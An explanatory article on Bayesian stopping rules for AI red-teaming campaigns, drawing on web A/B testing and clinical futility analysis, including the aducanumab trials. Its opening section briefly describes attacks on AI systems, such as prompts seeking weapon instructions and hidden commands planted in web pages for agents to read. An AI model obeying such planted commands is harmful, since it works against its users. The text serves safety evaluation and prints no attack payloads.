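# Expected-loss stopping rules for AI red-teaming campaigns, including stopping for futility

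## The decision to stop testing

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it, before or after its release, to learn how it fails. Testers write prompts meant to draw out instructions for making a weapon, or plant a hidden command in a web page that an AI agent will read, and record whether the system does something it should not. A planned series of such attacks is called a campaign. Campaigns cost money and take time, and no campaign can prove that nothing is left to find, so somebody has to decide when to stop.

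A team that has made 300 attempts on a new model without one success can release the model, hold it back, or keep testing. The clean run favours release, but less than it may seem to. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would produce 300 clean attempts about three times out of four, and one that fails once in a hundred would do so about one time in twenty. The decision also depends on how much harm a failure would do in public use, the losses from delay, the cost of another attempt, and what the team had reason to believe before testing. Bayesian decision theory combines all of this in one calculation. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but it is often hard to find honest numbers to put into it.

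### What the team is counting

An attempt is one try at producing a failure. A judge, either a person or a program, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The attack success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt, drawn by a stated procedure, produces a failure.

Much of the literature uses the same name for an observed fraction. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as the proportion of attempts that breach a model's safeguards, and warns that definitions vary between studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the fraction as an estimate of the underlying probability, which is what a tester wants to know. After a run with no breaches, the fraction is zero even though the probability is very likely higher.

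The team also needs to define what counts as one attempt. Many published success rates count harmful requests, and score a request as a success if any of many tries at it works. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a jailbreaking study that sampled 392 responses per request and reported 89 percent success, against 31 percent for a rival method that got a single scored response. If each try has a one in a hundred chance of working, at least one of 392 independent tries will work 98 percent of the time. A clean run of "300 attempts" could therefore describe 300 single tries or 300 requests that the team worked on for a day each, which would be very different evidence.

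Judges miss some real failures and wrongly flag some harmless responses. If a judge notices only half of the real failures and never raises a false alarm, the team sees failures at a rate of p/2, and its 300 clean attempts carry roughly as much evidence as 150 properly judged ones. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, the team would still record about three failures in 300 attempts on a model that never fails.

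The rate p also depends on more than the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four other factors: the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes p, even if the model stays the same, so p is different for a cleverer attacker.

A campaign can end in several ways. The team may find a failure, which is enough if it wanted only what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", a single example of bad behaviour. If the team wanted to know how often the model fails, the failure is one more data point. The team may also decide that it has tested long enough without finding a failure, or it may stop for futility, when further testing is too unlikely to change the decision to be worth its cost. Finally, it may run out of money or time. This is probably common, but it doesn't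 show whether the evidence is sufficient, and the team must still decide whether to release or hold the model based on what it has learned.

### Updating on a count

Before the first attempt, the team writes down its belief about p as a probability distribution, called the prior. For counts of this kind, statisticians usually take the prior from the Beta family, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) for two positive numbers a and b. The probability of seeing f failures in n attempts is proportional to p^f × (1−p)^(n−f). Bayes's rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add, and the result, called the posterior, is another Beta distribution with a + f in place of a and b + n − f in place of b. Its mean is (a + f)/(a + b + n). In effect, a and b are the numbers of failures and clean attempts that the team credits to the model before testing begins.

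Setting a and b both to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible at the start. The posterior mean is then (f + 1)/(n + 2). *Laplace's Rule of Succession* (Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt) gives the same formula for the probability that the next trial has a given outcome, so the posterior mean is also the team's probability that its next attempt will produce a failure. After 100 attempts, this probability is 1/102 (just under 1 percent) if there were no failures and 2/102 (just under 2 percent) if there was one.

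| Result | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Value that p lies below with 95% probability, uniform prior | Posterior mean, prior with a = b = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 0.50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.96% | 4.6% | 1.49% |
| 0 in 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 0.17% |

The last column uses the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know little. It halves the estimate after a clean run because the numerator is just a when f is zero. The data only increase the denominator, so the team's assumption about a directly affects the estimate.

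Bayes argued that the uniform prior was right for someone completely ignorant, but he seems to have had misgivings, which were part of the reason his paper was not published in his lifetime, according to the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*. The uniform prior looks odd for a model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. It puts half its weight on attack success rates above 50 percent, and before testing it gives a run of 300 clean attempts a probability of 1 in 301, though few red teams would find such a run that surprising. But a prior that strongly favors low success rates assumes part of what the campaign was meant to check. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, and *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) built prior assumptions about the failure probability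 openly into its formulas.

This updating assumes that the attempts are independent draws with the same p. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt don't meet that condition, so the formula will overstate what the team has learned from them.

### The price of each action

To choose between releasing and holding, the team needs a loss function as well as a posterior. The loss function gives the loss from each final action at every possible value of p. In a simple one, releasing causes a loss of K × p, where K, the exposure, is the loss if every attack after release succeeded. Holding causes a loss of D from the delay, whatever the value of p. The expected loss of an action is its loss averaged over the posterior.

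Because the loss K × p is linear in p, the expected loss of releasing is K times the posterior mean and does not depend on the posterior's spread. If harm grew faster than the success rate, for example because a model known to be easy to break attracts more attackers, the upper tail of the posterior would matter more and the mean would no longer be enough to calculate the expected loss.

As an invented example, let K be 1,000 units and D be 5, so that releasing and holding have the same expected loss when the mean of p is 0.5 percent. With a uniform prior and 100 clean attempts, releasing has an expected loss of 9.8, so the team should hold. After 300 clean attempts, the expected loss is 3.3, so the team should release. The decision switches from hold to release at the 199th clean attempt under the uniform prior and at the 100th under the Jeffreys prior, even though both priors are meant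 to express ignorance about p.

The calculation works only if it counts the loss from holding a model back. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026), which concerns automated systems that generate an output, check it and then decide whether to release it, uses a rule that always abstains as a reference point. This rule makes no false releases, but it is useless. A red team that counts only the harm of releasing will also never release a model, because some risk always remains. Kaur therefore sets the standard of evidence for deployment from two losses, the loss from deploying an unsafe model and the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one.

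### Two rules for stopping

People who say that a test should stop "when the expected loss is small enough" may have either of two rules in mind.

Under a threshold rule, the team sets an acceptable loss and stops testing once the expected loss of its better action falls below that figure. Under a value rule, the team stops once further data are worth less than they cost to collect. Both rules use the same posterior and loss function, but they can lead the team to stop at very different points.

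In the same invented example, suppose each attempt costs 0.002 units. A team with a loss threshold of 4 releases after 248 clean attempts. This is too early, because one more attempt would still be worth about 0.012 units, six times its cost. With a threshold of 1, the team needs 998 clean attempts. But from roughly the 400th onwards, a single failure would no longer raise the expected loss of releasing above the cost of holding, so the team would run about 600 more attempts even though no single one could change its decision.

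The threshold rule doesn't require a cost per attempt or a forecast of what further attempts might show, and a board or regulator can understand and debate the threshold. However, it compares the remaining risk with a fixed number rather than with the cost of reducing that risk. It also gives the team no way to stop when the results are bad if the threshold is set too low. Holding carries a known loss of 5 units in the example, so with any threshold below 5, the campaign can end only in release. If failures keep turning up, the team will need some other reason to stop.

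The value rule depends on what new data are worth, and health economics has clear terms for this. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of sample information as the expected benefit of the decision made after seeing the data, minus the expected benefit of the decision made now. The expected net benefit of sampling is that value minus the cost of collecting the data. The tester calculates both before collecting the data, by averaging over the possible results.

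It follows that data have value only if they can change the action. A Stanford teaching slide titled *Value-of-Information* puts this down as a basic property, and the arithmetic bears it out. Take the team with 300 clean attempts, which would release now at an expected loss of 3.3. If the next attempt is clean, it will still release. If the next attempt produces a failure, which has probability 1/302, the posterior mean rises to 2/303, releasing would cost 6.6, and the team will hold at a cost of 5. The failure would save it 1.6 units. Multiply by 1/302 and the attempt is worth about 0.005 units. That is a small sum, but it is more than the price of 0.002, so the team should make the attempt. Had both results led to release, the attempt would have been worth nothing to this decision, however interesting the transcript. (The transcript may of course help the engineers who have to repair the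 model. That is a different benefit, and a team that wants to count it has to put it into the loss function.)

### Looking one attempt ahead, and further

The calculation above applies the one-step look-ahead rule, which is to stop when one further attempt, followed by stopping, is worth less than it costs. Thomas Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* also calls it the myopic rule. In the example, it ends the campaign after 348 clean attempts. Clinical statisticians have applied the same idea to whole stages of a trial. *Bayesian adaptive decision-theoretic designs for multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* describes a design by Cheng and Shen that stops the trial at any interim look at the data where one more stage would cost more than the expected reduction in loss.

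The one-step rule can end a campaign too early. It never wrongly continues one, because whenever it favours continuing, making a single attempt and then stopping is at least as good as stopping at once. The earlier team with only 100 clean attempts would hold, at a loss of 5. It would still hold after one more attempt, whether clean or failed, so under the one-step rule the next attempt is worthless and the campaign should end. But suppose the team plans to continue until it either sees a failure or reaches 300 clean attempts. It has about one chance in three of reaching 300, where it can release at an expected loss of 3.3 instead of holding at 5. The plan takes 111 attempts on average, which adds 0.22 to the loss. Its total expected loss is therefore about 4.65, which is less than the loss from holding now. The one-step rule is safe only in problems with a particular structure, roughly those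 in which a signal to stop, once given, would never be withdrawn.

The full remedy is backward induction, which means solving the problem from its last step to its first. Suppose the team can run at most 300 attempts. After the 300th it can only release or hold, so for each possible number of failures it records which action has the lower expected loss, and what that loss is. Then it steps back to the 299th. For each possible number of failures there, it compares the lower expected loss from stopping with the cost of one more attempt plus the average of the two losses already calculated for the next step, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It records the smaller figure and steps back again. The finished table shows whether to continue testing at each count of attempts and failures.

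The method generally becomes unmanageable very fast. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the example of observations that can each take ten values over 20 stages, which is too large for a computer if the whole history matters. A red-teaming campaign with a single constant p is much easier because only the numbers of attempts and failures matter. For 300 attempts, a table with one entry for each possible pair of counts has about 45,000 entries. If the team changes its methods as it learns, or the attempts influence one another, the two counts are no longer enough and the table grows.

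The opening chapter of Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines the cost of stopping after n observations, for the general problem, as the lowest expected loss among the available actions plus n times the cost of an observation. The tester looks for the stopping rule that minimizes the average of this sum. The choice of final action can be settled separately, because whenever the tester stops, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss at that moment.

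### Origins

The theory grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) recounts the story from the memoirs of W. Allen Wallis, who directed a group of statisticians at Columbia University. Trials of new ordnance required thousands of rounds, and a general remarked that an experienced officer could often tell much sooner that a design was far better or worse than hoped. In 1943 Wallis and Milton Friedman looked for a mechanical rule for stopping early, decided that the problem needed a better mathematician, and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic at first, but within days he had found that such tests existed and were more powerful than the usual ones. In his *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), the investigator chooses two tolerable risks of error and accumulates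 cases until the evidence is strong enough for one action or the other, most commonly accepting or rejecting a lot of manufactured articles. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) assigns explicit losses to both mistakes and observations, and at every stage the investigator either stops and acts or gathers more information. Blackwell later conceded to DeGroot, in *A Conversation with David Blackwell*, that Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz had done similar work first and received too little credit for it, but he maintained that the method of calculating backward from the last decision was new. The statistician Herman Chernoff regarded that argument as essentially the origin of dynamic programming, which applies the same method to sequential decisions in general.

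## A web experiment that stops when the expected loss is small

Website owners have used expected-loss stopping for about a decade. In a web experiment, or A/B test, the owner shows visitors either page A or page B at random and counts how many in each group convert, meaning they buy, sign up or do whatever else the page is for. The owner then keeps one page and drops the other.

The best-known rule comes from Stucchio's (2015) *Bayesian A/B Testing at VWO*, a white paper for a company that sells web-testing software. Customers usually asked for the probability that B was better than A. Stucchio thought this probability was a poor guide to when to stop because it "treats all errors as equally bad". Keeping a page that converts 10.00 percent of visitors instead of one that converts 10.01 percent is an error, but it is too small to justify another month of testing.

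Stucchio therefore measures the size of the mistake. If the owner keeps B but A was better, the loss is the difference between the two conversion rates. If B was at least as good, the loss is zero. The tester picks a loss ε, often called the "threshold of caring", that is so small nobody would mind it. Under this threshold rule, the tester periodically computes the expected loss of keeping each page and ends the test as soon as either expected loss falls below ε.

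### The integral and its closed form

Let x and y be the true conversion rates of A and B, and let f and g be their posterior densities. Keeping B loses x − y wherever x is larger than y, so its expected loss is

L(B) = ∫₀¹ ∫ᵧ¹ (x − y) f(x) g(y) dx dy

where the inner integral runs over x from y to 1. With uniform priors, f is a Beta(a, b) density, in which a is one more than the number of A's visitors who converted and b is one more than the number who did not. The density g is Beta(c, d), with c and d counted the same way for B.

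Multiplying a Beta(a, b) density by x gives a Beta(a + 1, b) density times the constant a/(a + b), which is the mean. Splitting x − y into its two terms therefore turns the double integral into two probabilities. Write H(a, b, c, d) for the probability that a draw from Beta(a, b) exceeds an independent draw from Beta(c, d). Then

L(B) = a/(a + b) × H(a + 1, b, c, d) − c/(c + d) × H(a, b, c + 1, d)

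It remains to find H. When a and b are whole numbers, the probability that a Beta(a, b) draw exceeds a fixed value y equals the probability of getting fewer than a successes before the b-th failure, in independent trials that each succeed with probability y. That is the sum of C(b + i − 1, i) × yⁱ × (1 − y)ᵇ for i from 0 to a − 1, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging each term over the posterior for y gives

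H(a, b, c, d) = Σ C(b + i − 1, i) × β(c + i, b + d) / β(c, d), for i from 0 to a − 1

with β(u, v) = (u − 1)! (v − 1)! / (u + v − 1)!. Swapping the two pages' parameters gives L(A). As a check, before any data all four parameters are 1, and the formula gives ½ × ⅔ − ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. This is the right answer for two rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

### 100 conversions against 120

Suppose 1,000 visitors saw each page, and 100 converted on A and 120 on B. The posteriors are Beta(101, 901) and Beta(121, 881). B has about an 8 percent probability of being the worse page, and the expected loss of keeping it is about 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point. The expected loss of keeping A is about 0.02.

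The expected loss of B is so small because B has only an 8 percent chance of being worse, and that chance is multiplied by an average shortfall of only about 0.6 percentage points when it is worse. Nearly all of the 8 percent comes from differences too small to matter much.

With ε at 0.002, the tester would keep B and stop. If the observed rates had been 10 and 12 percent throughout, the test would have ended after roughly 440 visitors per page, when B still had about a 17 percent chance of being worse. If the observed rates are instead exactly tied at 10 percent, the posterior for the difference keeps narrowing around zero, and the expected loss of keeping either page drops below 0.002 after about 7,200 visitors per page. The tester can then stop without knowing which page is better, because there is good evidence that the choice makes little difference.

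The loss function measures an absolute difference in conversion rates, so ε has to be an absolute difference too. Stucchio's example sets ε at 0.002 for a tester who would not mind a 0.2 percent drop. If the tester meant 0.2 percent of a 10 percent rate, ε should be 0.0002, and the test with 100 and 120 conversions should continue. A sensible ε also depends on future traffic, which the formula leaves out. An expected loss of 0.0005 per visitor comes to about 500 conversions over the next million visitors.

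You also can't tell from the threshold how long a test will take. Tests take longest when the two pages convert equally well. The number of visitors needed then grows with the inverse square of ε, so at 0.0001 the test would need about 2.9 million per page. Pananos (2024), in *How Long to Run a Bayesian AB Test*, reports that colleagues always asked how long a test would run and that they couldn't work this out from a loss threshold. Pananos prefers the expected value of sample information, which the value rule uses, and tried it on 1,000 simulated tests of pages converting at 10 and 10.3 percent. After one week's data, Pananos forecast how likely another week was to reverse the choice, and the forecasts were fairly close to the actual frequencies.

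### What repeated checking does

A tester who follows Stucchio's rule looks at the results many times and stops at a favourable moment. In conventional statistics this is a well-known way to fool oneself. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce an impressive lead, so a test designed to declare a false winner 5 percent of the time does so far more often. (A false winner here means that the tester declares B better when the two pages are equal.)

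Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, compared several stopping rules by simulation. They ran 10,000 simulated tests with normally distributed observations (standard deviation 1), checking the results after every 50 observations per page and allowing up to 5,000 per page. In one condition the pages were equal, and in the other B was better by 0.2. The Bayes factor in the table is the probability of the data if there is a difference, divided by their probability if there is none.

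| Stopping rule | B declared winner when the pages are equal | Average observations per page before stopping, when B is better |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value below 0.05 | 30.3% | 185 |
| Posterior probability that B is better above 95%, flat prior | 30.3% | 185 |
| Expected loss below 0.02, flat prior | 49.9% | 85 |
| Bayes factor above 20 | 1.6–1.9% | 502–525 |

The first two rows match because, with a flat prior, the two rules are algebraically the same. Stopping at 95 percent is therefore no safer when the calculation is Bayesian.

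The high error rate for expected loss comes mainly from the rule always picking a winner, rather than from repeated checking. In this design, even an exact tie meets the threshold after about 800 observations per page, so every test ends with a winner well before the limit, and when the pages are equal that winner is B half the time. A tester who looked only once, at the 800th observation, and kept whichever page was ahead would have the same 50 percent rate. Stucchio's loss function assigns these errors zero loss because the pages are equal.

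A fairer test of the rule is whether the average loss at stopping stays within the threshold. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, using a simplified experiment that compared one page's unknown conversion rate with a known rate of 50 percent. They drew the page's true rate from a Beta(100, 100) distribution, usually between about 43 and 57 percent, and ran 5,000 simulations with up to 1,000 looks each. When the tester's prior was that same distribution, the average loss matched the threshold regardless of the number of looks, but with a flat prior it exceeded the threshold. A flat prior treats a true rate of 70 percent as no less likely than one of 51 percent, so the tester reads an early lead as a real difference when it is mostly luck.

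Maharaj and colleagues also ran 10,000 tests of identical pages, each converting 10 percent of visitors, and found that the rule did not control false alarms. This result deserves less weight because they counted any decision to stop as an error, and the rule is meant to stop when the pages tie. They acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not aim to control false alarms, but they wanted that control for Adobe's commercial platform, so they chose confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the user stops.

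### The dispute over optional stopping

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether Bayesians need to worry about "optional stopping", the practice of looking at the data to decide whether to collect more. In *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) argue that Bayesians do not. They prove that posterior odds keep their meaning at any stopping time, so among all the tests that stop with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a real effect, nine have a real effect for every one that has none.

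Any sequence of results on which the tester would stop with a Bayes factor of 9 is nine times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. The decision to stop depends only on the sequence, so it comes at the same point in both cases. The total probability of all such sequences is therefore also nine times as high if the effect is real.

Deng and colleagues simulated 100,000 tests of up to 100 observations each, half with no effect and half with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and declared a winner at odds of 9 to 1. Checking continuously instead of once at the end raised the share of no-effect tests with a declared winner from 1.8 to 6.0 percent. But it also raised the share of real effects found from 47 to 60 percent, and the share of declared winners that were false rose only to 9 percent, still below the 10 percent that odds of 9 to 1 allow. The rate of false winners among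 no-effect tests can therefore triple while the posterior odds remain valid, because those odds describe how many declared winners are false, not how many no-effect tests produce a winner.

The theorem holds only if the prior odds are right, the decision to stop uses only past and present data, and the analysis includes all the data. Deng and colleagues warn against running a test to the end and then going back to pick the moment when the result looked best. They also warn against changing a feature and retesting it until it wins, while analyzing only the latest test each time.

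de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, don't dispute the mathematics. Their target is the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had simulated tests that ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or for at most 25 observations, and found that the odds stayed accurate. But Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. In practice most people use a default prior chosen for convenience, which they would not bet on. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the true values instead of drawing them from the prior, the odds stopped being accurate under optional stopping for most kinds of default prior. Only someone whose prior adequately represents their actual beliefs, they conclude, can say that optional stopping is fully under control. *Are Multi-Armed Bandits Susceptible to Peeking?* (2018) found a similar dependence on the prior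 for two measures that web testers commonly use.

Both sides seem right about what they prove, and the practical question is where the prior comes from. Deng and colleagues propose estimating it from a company's past experiments, and Schultzberg and Frånberg say a reliable estimate needs around 200 of them, all from the same program. A large website may have that many. A red team facing a new model has only a handful of earlier campaigns, run against different systems with different methods, so its prior is much closer to the kind de Heide and Grünwald worry about.

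*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compared the decision on day 7 with the result on day 14 for 345 real experiments from a single month. A simple rule based on a 90 percent uncertainty interval, with no adjustment for the early look, would have led to 78 launches, and 50 of those experiments ended neutral. Some of the 50 may have had small effects that two weeks could not detect, so 50 is an upper estimate of the number of false winners. A rule that forecast the final result would have led to only 26 launches, of which 8 ended neutral.

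### When a false winner costs nothing

If launching a useless change has no downside, there is a good case for launching despite heavy doubt. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, Goldberg and Johndrow (2017) estimated the distribution of true effects from eBay's 2016 experiments and looked for the p-value cutoff that would bring in the most revenue. At a typical level of noise, the best cutoff was about 0.45, which means launching almost any change that is ahead in its test. They also offer an explanation for the usual cutoff of 0.05. Teams at eBay often modified a failed feature and tested it again, and dividing 0.45 by nine attempts gives 0.05.

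Expected-loss stopping loses its advantage once each launch carries even a small penalty. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated a program in which 70 percent of changes had no effect, and added a fixed penalty for each launch to cover things like maintenance and more complicated code. Expected-loss stopping did best with no penalty. Once the penalty reached about 2 percent of the average size of a real effect, a lenient Bayes-factor rule did better, because it launched 18 percent of the changes while expected-loss stopping launched half. Both researchers work at Spotify, which has not adopted Bayesian testing and counts shipping and maintaining changes that do not improve the product among the bad decisions it wants to limit.

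The rule's poor record on false winners is therefore a fault only if the loss function leaves something out. This is a concern for a red team because its loss function is most likely to leave out harm.

### What a red-teaming campaign lacks

A web tester measures two live pages at once, but a red team usually tests one system, and its attempts don't measure the loss from holding that system back. The team can instead compare p, the attack success rate, with a known rate, as in the one-page experiment of Maharaj and colleagues. In the earlier release example, with K at 1,000 and D at 5, that known rate can be 0.5 percent, where the two actions break even. With a uniform prior and 300 clean attempts, there is still a 22 percent chance that p is above the break-even rate. The expected loss of releasing, measured against the better action as Stucchio does, is about 0.7 units. (The earlier figure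 of 3.3 counted all the harm from release, including cases where releasing was the right choice.) The break-even rate is only as accurate as the team's estimate of D, which more attempts won't improve.

The loss on a website is also bounded and in the same units that the test measures. The tester counts conversions, can lose at most one per visitor, and can work out their money value later. A red team counts successful attacks but cares about the harm they would do, which could range from an embarrassing reply to help with a weapon, so it has to get K from outside the campaign. If its K is ten times too low, the true break-even rate is 0.05 percent, and 300 clean attempts are far too few. A team that cannot agree on K may have to limit its worst-case regret instead.

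Representative traffic is probably the hardest of these features to replace. The visitors in a web experiment are a random sample of the people using the site, so the measured rates should apply to later visitors, at least if the test covers a full week and tastes don't change. Attackers choose their methods, share the ones that work, and may spend far longer on a system than the red team did, so the red team's attempts are not a random sample of the attacks that follow release. More attempts by the same team with the same methods narrow the posterior around that team's success rate, and the expected loss can fall below any threshold while attackers' success rate after release stays unknown.

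Finally, a website owner who has kept the wrong page loses a few sales and can switch back within minutes. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it, but cannot undo the harm already done. A developer that publishes the model's weights cannot patch or withdraw the copies people download, so its K has to cover whatever people do with those copies for as long as they keep them.

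## A clinical trial that stops for futility

A web test under Stucchio's rule always ends with the owner choosing a page. Researchers can also stop a clinical trial because the treatment has too little chance of succeeding, which is called stopping for futility. They look at the data partway through, in an interim analysis, and judge whether data from the remaining patients could still turn a poor result into a good one.

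The main reason to stop is ethical. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) asks how researchers can justify keeping patients in a trial once the data show that the treatment is not viable, particularly when a new drug may carry unknown long-term risks. There is also a financial reason, since a company may be more willing to start a long and expensive trial if it doesn't have to finish it. Short trials of low-risk treatments may not need a futility analysis at all.

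Futility rules are especially common in phase II cancer trials, which screen out weak drugs before the much larger phase III trials. Lee and Liu (2008), in *A predictive probability design for phase II cancer clinical trials*, trace the first such design to Gehan, who proposed treating a small group and abandoning the drug if nobody responded. With 14 patients, a drug that works in one patient out of five would be abandoned about 4 percent of the time (0.8 to the power of 14). The arithmetic is the same as for a run of attacks that all fail, but in the trial a count of zero is a bad result.

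### Conditional power

Later rules use a forecast of the final result. Conditional power is the probability that the completed trial will succeed, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the patients still to come. Lan, Simon and Halperin based a stopping rule on it in 1982 and called the method stochastic curtailment.

Take a large trial that compares a drug with a placebo. Let Z be the observed difference divided by its standard error when a fraction t of the data is in, and let z be the value that this statistic must exceed at the end, usually 1.96. Let θ be the average final value of the statistic if the assumed effect is correct. The conditional power is then

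CP(θ) = Φ( (Z√t + θ(1 − t) − z) / √(1 − t) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data already collected contribute Z√t to the final statistic. The remaining data will contribute θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t.

The result depends heavily on θ. Researchers often use the effect they hoped for when designing the trial, but this is optimistic if the interim results are weak. They can instead assume the current trend will continue, which sets θ to Z/√t, but interim estimates are very imprecise. Gallo and Roychoudhury give the example of a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 10 units. If the estimate halfway through is 5 units, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, so the drug could be useless or better than hoped.

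### Predictive probability

A Bayesian doesn't have to pick one value of θ. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Blackburn proposed in 1986 to average the conditional power over the posterior distribution π:

PP = ∫ CP(θ) π(θ | data) dθ

This is the predictive probability of success. In a single-arm trial, where every patient gets the drug and either responds or doesn't, it becomes a finite sum. Suppose that x of the first n patients responded, that m patients remain, and that the trial needs at least s more responses to succeed. With a Beta(a, b) prior on the response rate,

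PP = Σ C(m, i) × β(a + x + i, b + n − x + m − i) / β(a + x, b + n − x), for i from s to m

where β is the beta function from the web test, extended to fractional values.

Lee and Liu work through a trial with at most 40 patients and a Beta(0.6, 0.4) prior. The drug succeeds if the posterior probability that its response rate is above 60 percent is greater than 0.90 at the end of the trial. That takes 28 responses, because 27 would give a probability of only 0.84. Of the first 23 patients, 16 have responded, so the drug needs 12 more responses from the last 17. The formula gives a predictive probability of 0.5656, which is above the futility cut-off of 0.10, so the trial continues.

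The table extends their example to weaker interim results. It also gives the conditional power twice, once assuming a true response rate of 80 percent and once assuming the true rate equals the one observed so far.

| Responses in 23 patients | Still needed from 17 | Conditional power, true rate 80% | Conditional power, observed rate | Predictive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 89% | 58% | 57% |
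| 15 | 13 | 76% | 24% | 30% |
| 14 | 14 | 55% | 5% | 11% |
| 13 | 15 | 31% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

With 14 responses and a cut-off of 10 percent, researchers who project the observed rate forward would stop, while those who use the predictive probability would continue by a narrow margin. The predictive probability is higher because it allows for the possibility that the response rate among the first 23 patients was low by chance.

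A stopping rule based only on the current posterior can continue a trial that can no longer succeed, because it doesn't account for how many patients are left. Lee and Liu tried such a rule on a 36-patient lung cancer trial in which the drug needed 11 responses. The rule let the trial continue with 6 responses after 32 patients, although the last four could bring the total only to 10.

### What the cut-off does

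A higher cut-off stops more trials of useless drugs, but it also stops more trials of effective ones. The next table shows both effects for the 40-patient trial, with a single interim analysis after 23 patients. The effective drug has a true response rate of 80 percent, and the useless one has a rate of 60 percent, no better than the standard treatment.

| Futility cut-off | Stop at this many responses or fewer | Chance of abandoning the effective drug | Chance of stopping the useless drug |
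|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 0.3% | 29% |
| 10% | 13 | 0.9% | 44% |
| 20% | 14 | 2.7% | 61% |
| 40% | 15 | 7.2% | 76% |
| 60% | 16 | 16% | 88% |

Raising the cut-off from 10 to 20 percent triples the chance of abandoning the effective drug. That chance is still small, and the trial would stop early for many more useless drugs, so a 20 percent cut-off could be reasonable here. The case for 60 percent is much weaker.

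More frequent checks increase the chance of rejecting an effective drug. In the designs that Lee and Liu recommend, researchers check after every patient from the tenth onwards. For a lung cancer drug that had to beat a 20 percent response rate, one design has 41 patients and a cut-off of 0.3 percent. It rejects a drug with a 40 percent response rate 6.2 percent of the time. Another design has 42 patients and a cut-off of 4.3 percent, and rejects the same drug 8.3 percent of the time, despite the extra patient. But the second design reduces the average number of patients who receive a useless drug from about 30 to 24.

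Stopping early for futility also makes a drug look less effective on average, because trials with unlucky starts end before their results can recover. In Lee and Liu's simulations of a tongue cancer trial, the estimated response rate averaged 55 percent when the true rate was 60 percent.

### Putting a price on continuing

Lee and Liu search for cut-offs that keep the two error rates within set limits, which were 10 percent each in the lung cancer trial. They deliberately leave out a loss function. A decision-theoretic rule uses one to derive the cut-off from what the researchers stand to gain and what they have to spend.

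In the simplest version, a successful trial is worth G, each further patient costs c, and stopping now is worth nothing. Finishing the trial is then worth G × PP − c × m, so the researchers should continue as long as

PP > c × m / G

With 17 patients left, a cut-off of 10 percent is right if success is worth 170 times the cost of one patient. If that ratio stays the same, the cut-off should fall as the trial nears its end, because there are fewer patients left to pay for. With five patients left, it should be about 3 percent, so a researcher who keeps it at 10 percent would stop too readily near the end.

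This version assumes that the researchers must either stop now or finish the trial. In practice they can look again after the next patient. Let V(n, x) be the value of having seen x responses in n patients, and let q be the posterior mean response rate, (a + x)/(a + b + n). Then

V(n, x) = max{ 0, −c + q × V(n + 1, x + 1) + (1 − q) × V(n + 1, x) }

At the maximum sample size, V is G if the drug has succeeded and zero if it hasn't. Backward induction from there gives the earlier values of V, as in the release example. The option to stop later never makes continuing less valuable, so the full rule never stops a trial that the simple rule would continue.

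Lee and Liu credit Sylvester with a phase II design that minimizes expected loss. In 1988, Berry and Ho used decision theory to derive stopping boundaries for one-sided trials, and in 1994 Lewis and Berry evaluated such designs by their conventional error rates. The hard part is setting G, because a company might count future sales, while a patient would count extra years of life. Success should also be worth less if the drug doesn't work, so a more careful calculation would subtract the harm of approving a useless drug.

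### The aducanumab trials

In 2015 the drug company Biogen began two nearly identical phase III trials of aducanumab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease. The trials, called ENGAGE and EMERGE, enrolled 3,285 patients in total and compared two doses of the drug with a placebo. The main outcome was the change in a dementia rating after 78 weeks.

Biogen planned a futility analysis for when about half the patients in each trial had reached that point. Biogen would calculate conditional power separately for each trial, assuming that both trials would continue with the same effect, estimated from their combined data. A trial could stop if its conditional power was below 20 percent.

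According to Gallo and Roychoudhury, the high dose was 18 percent better than placebo in EMERGE and 15 percent worse in ENGAGE at the interim analysis. The conditional power was 12 percent for EMERGE and 0 percent for ENGAGE. The independent data monitoring committee recommended stopping both trials, and Biogen and its partner Eisai announced on 21 March that they were doing so (Biogen and Eisai, 2019).

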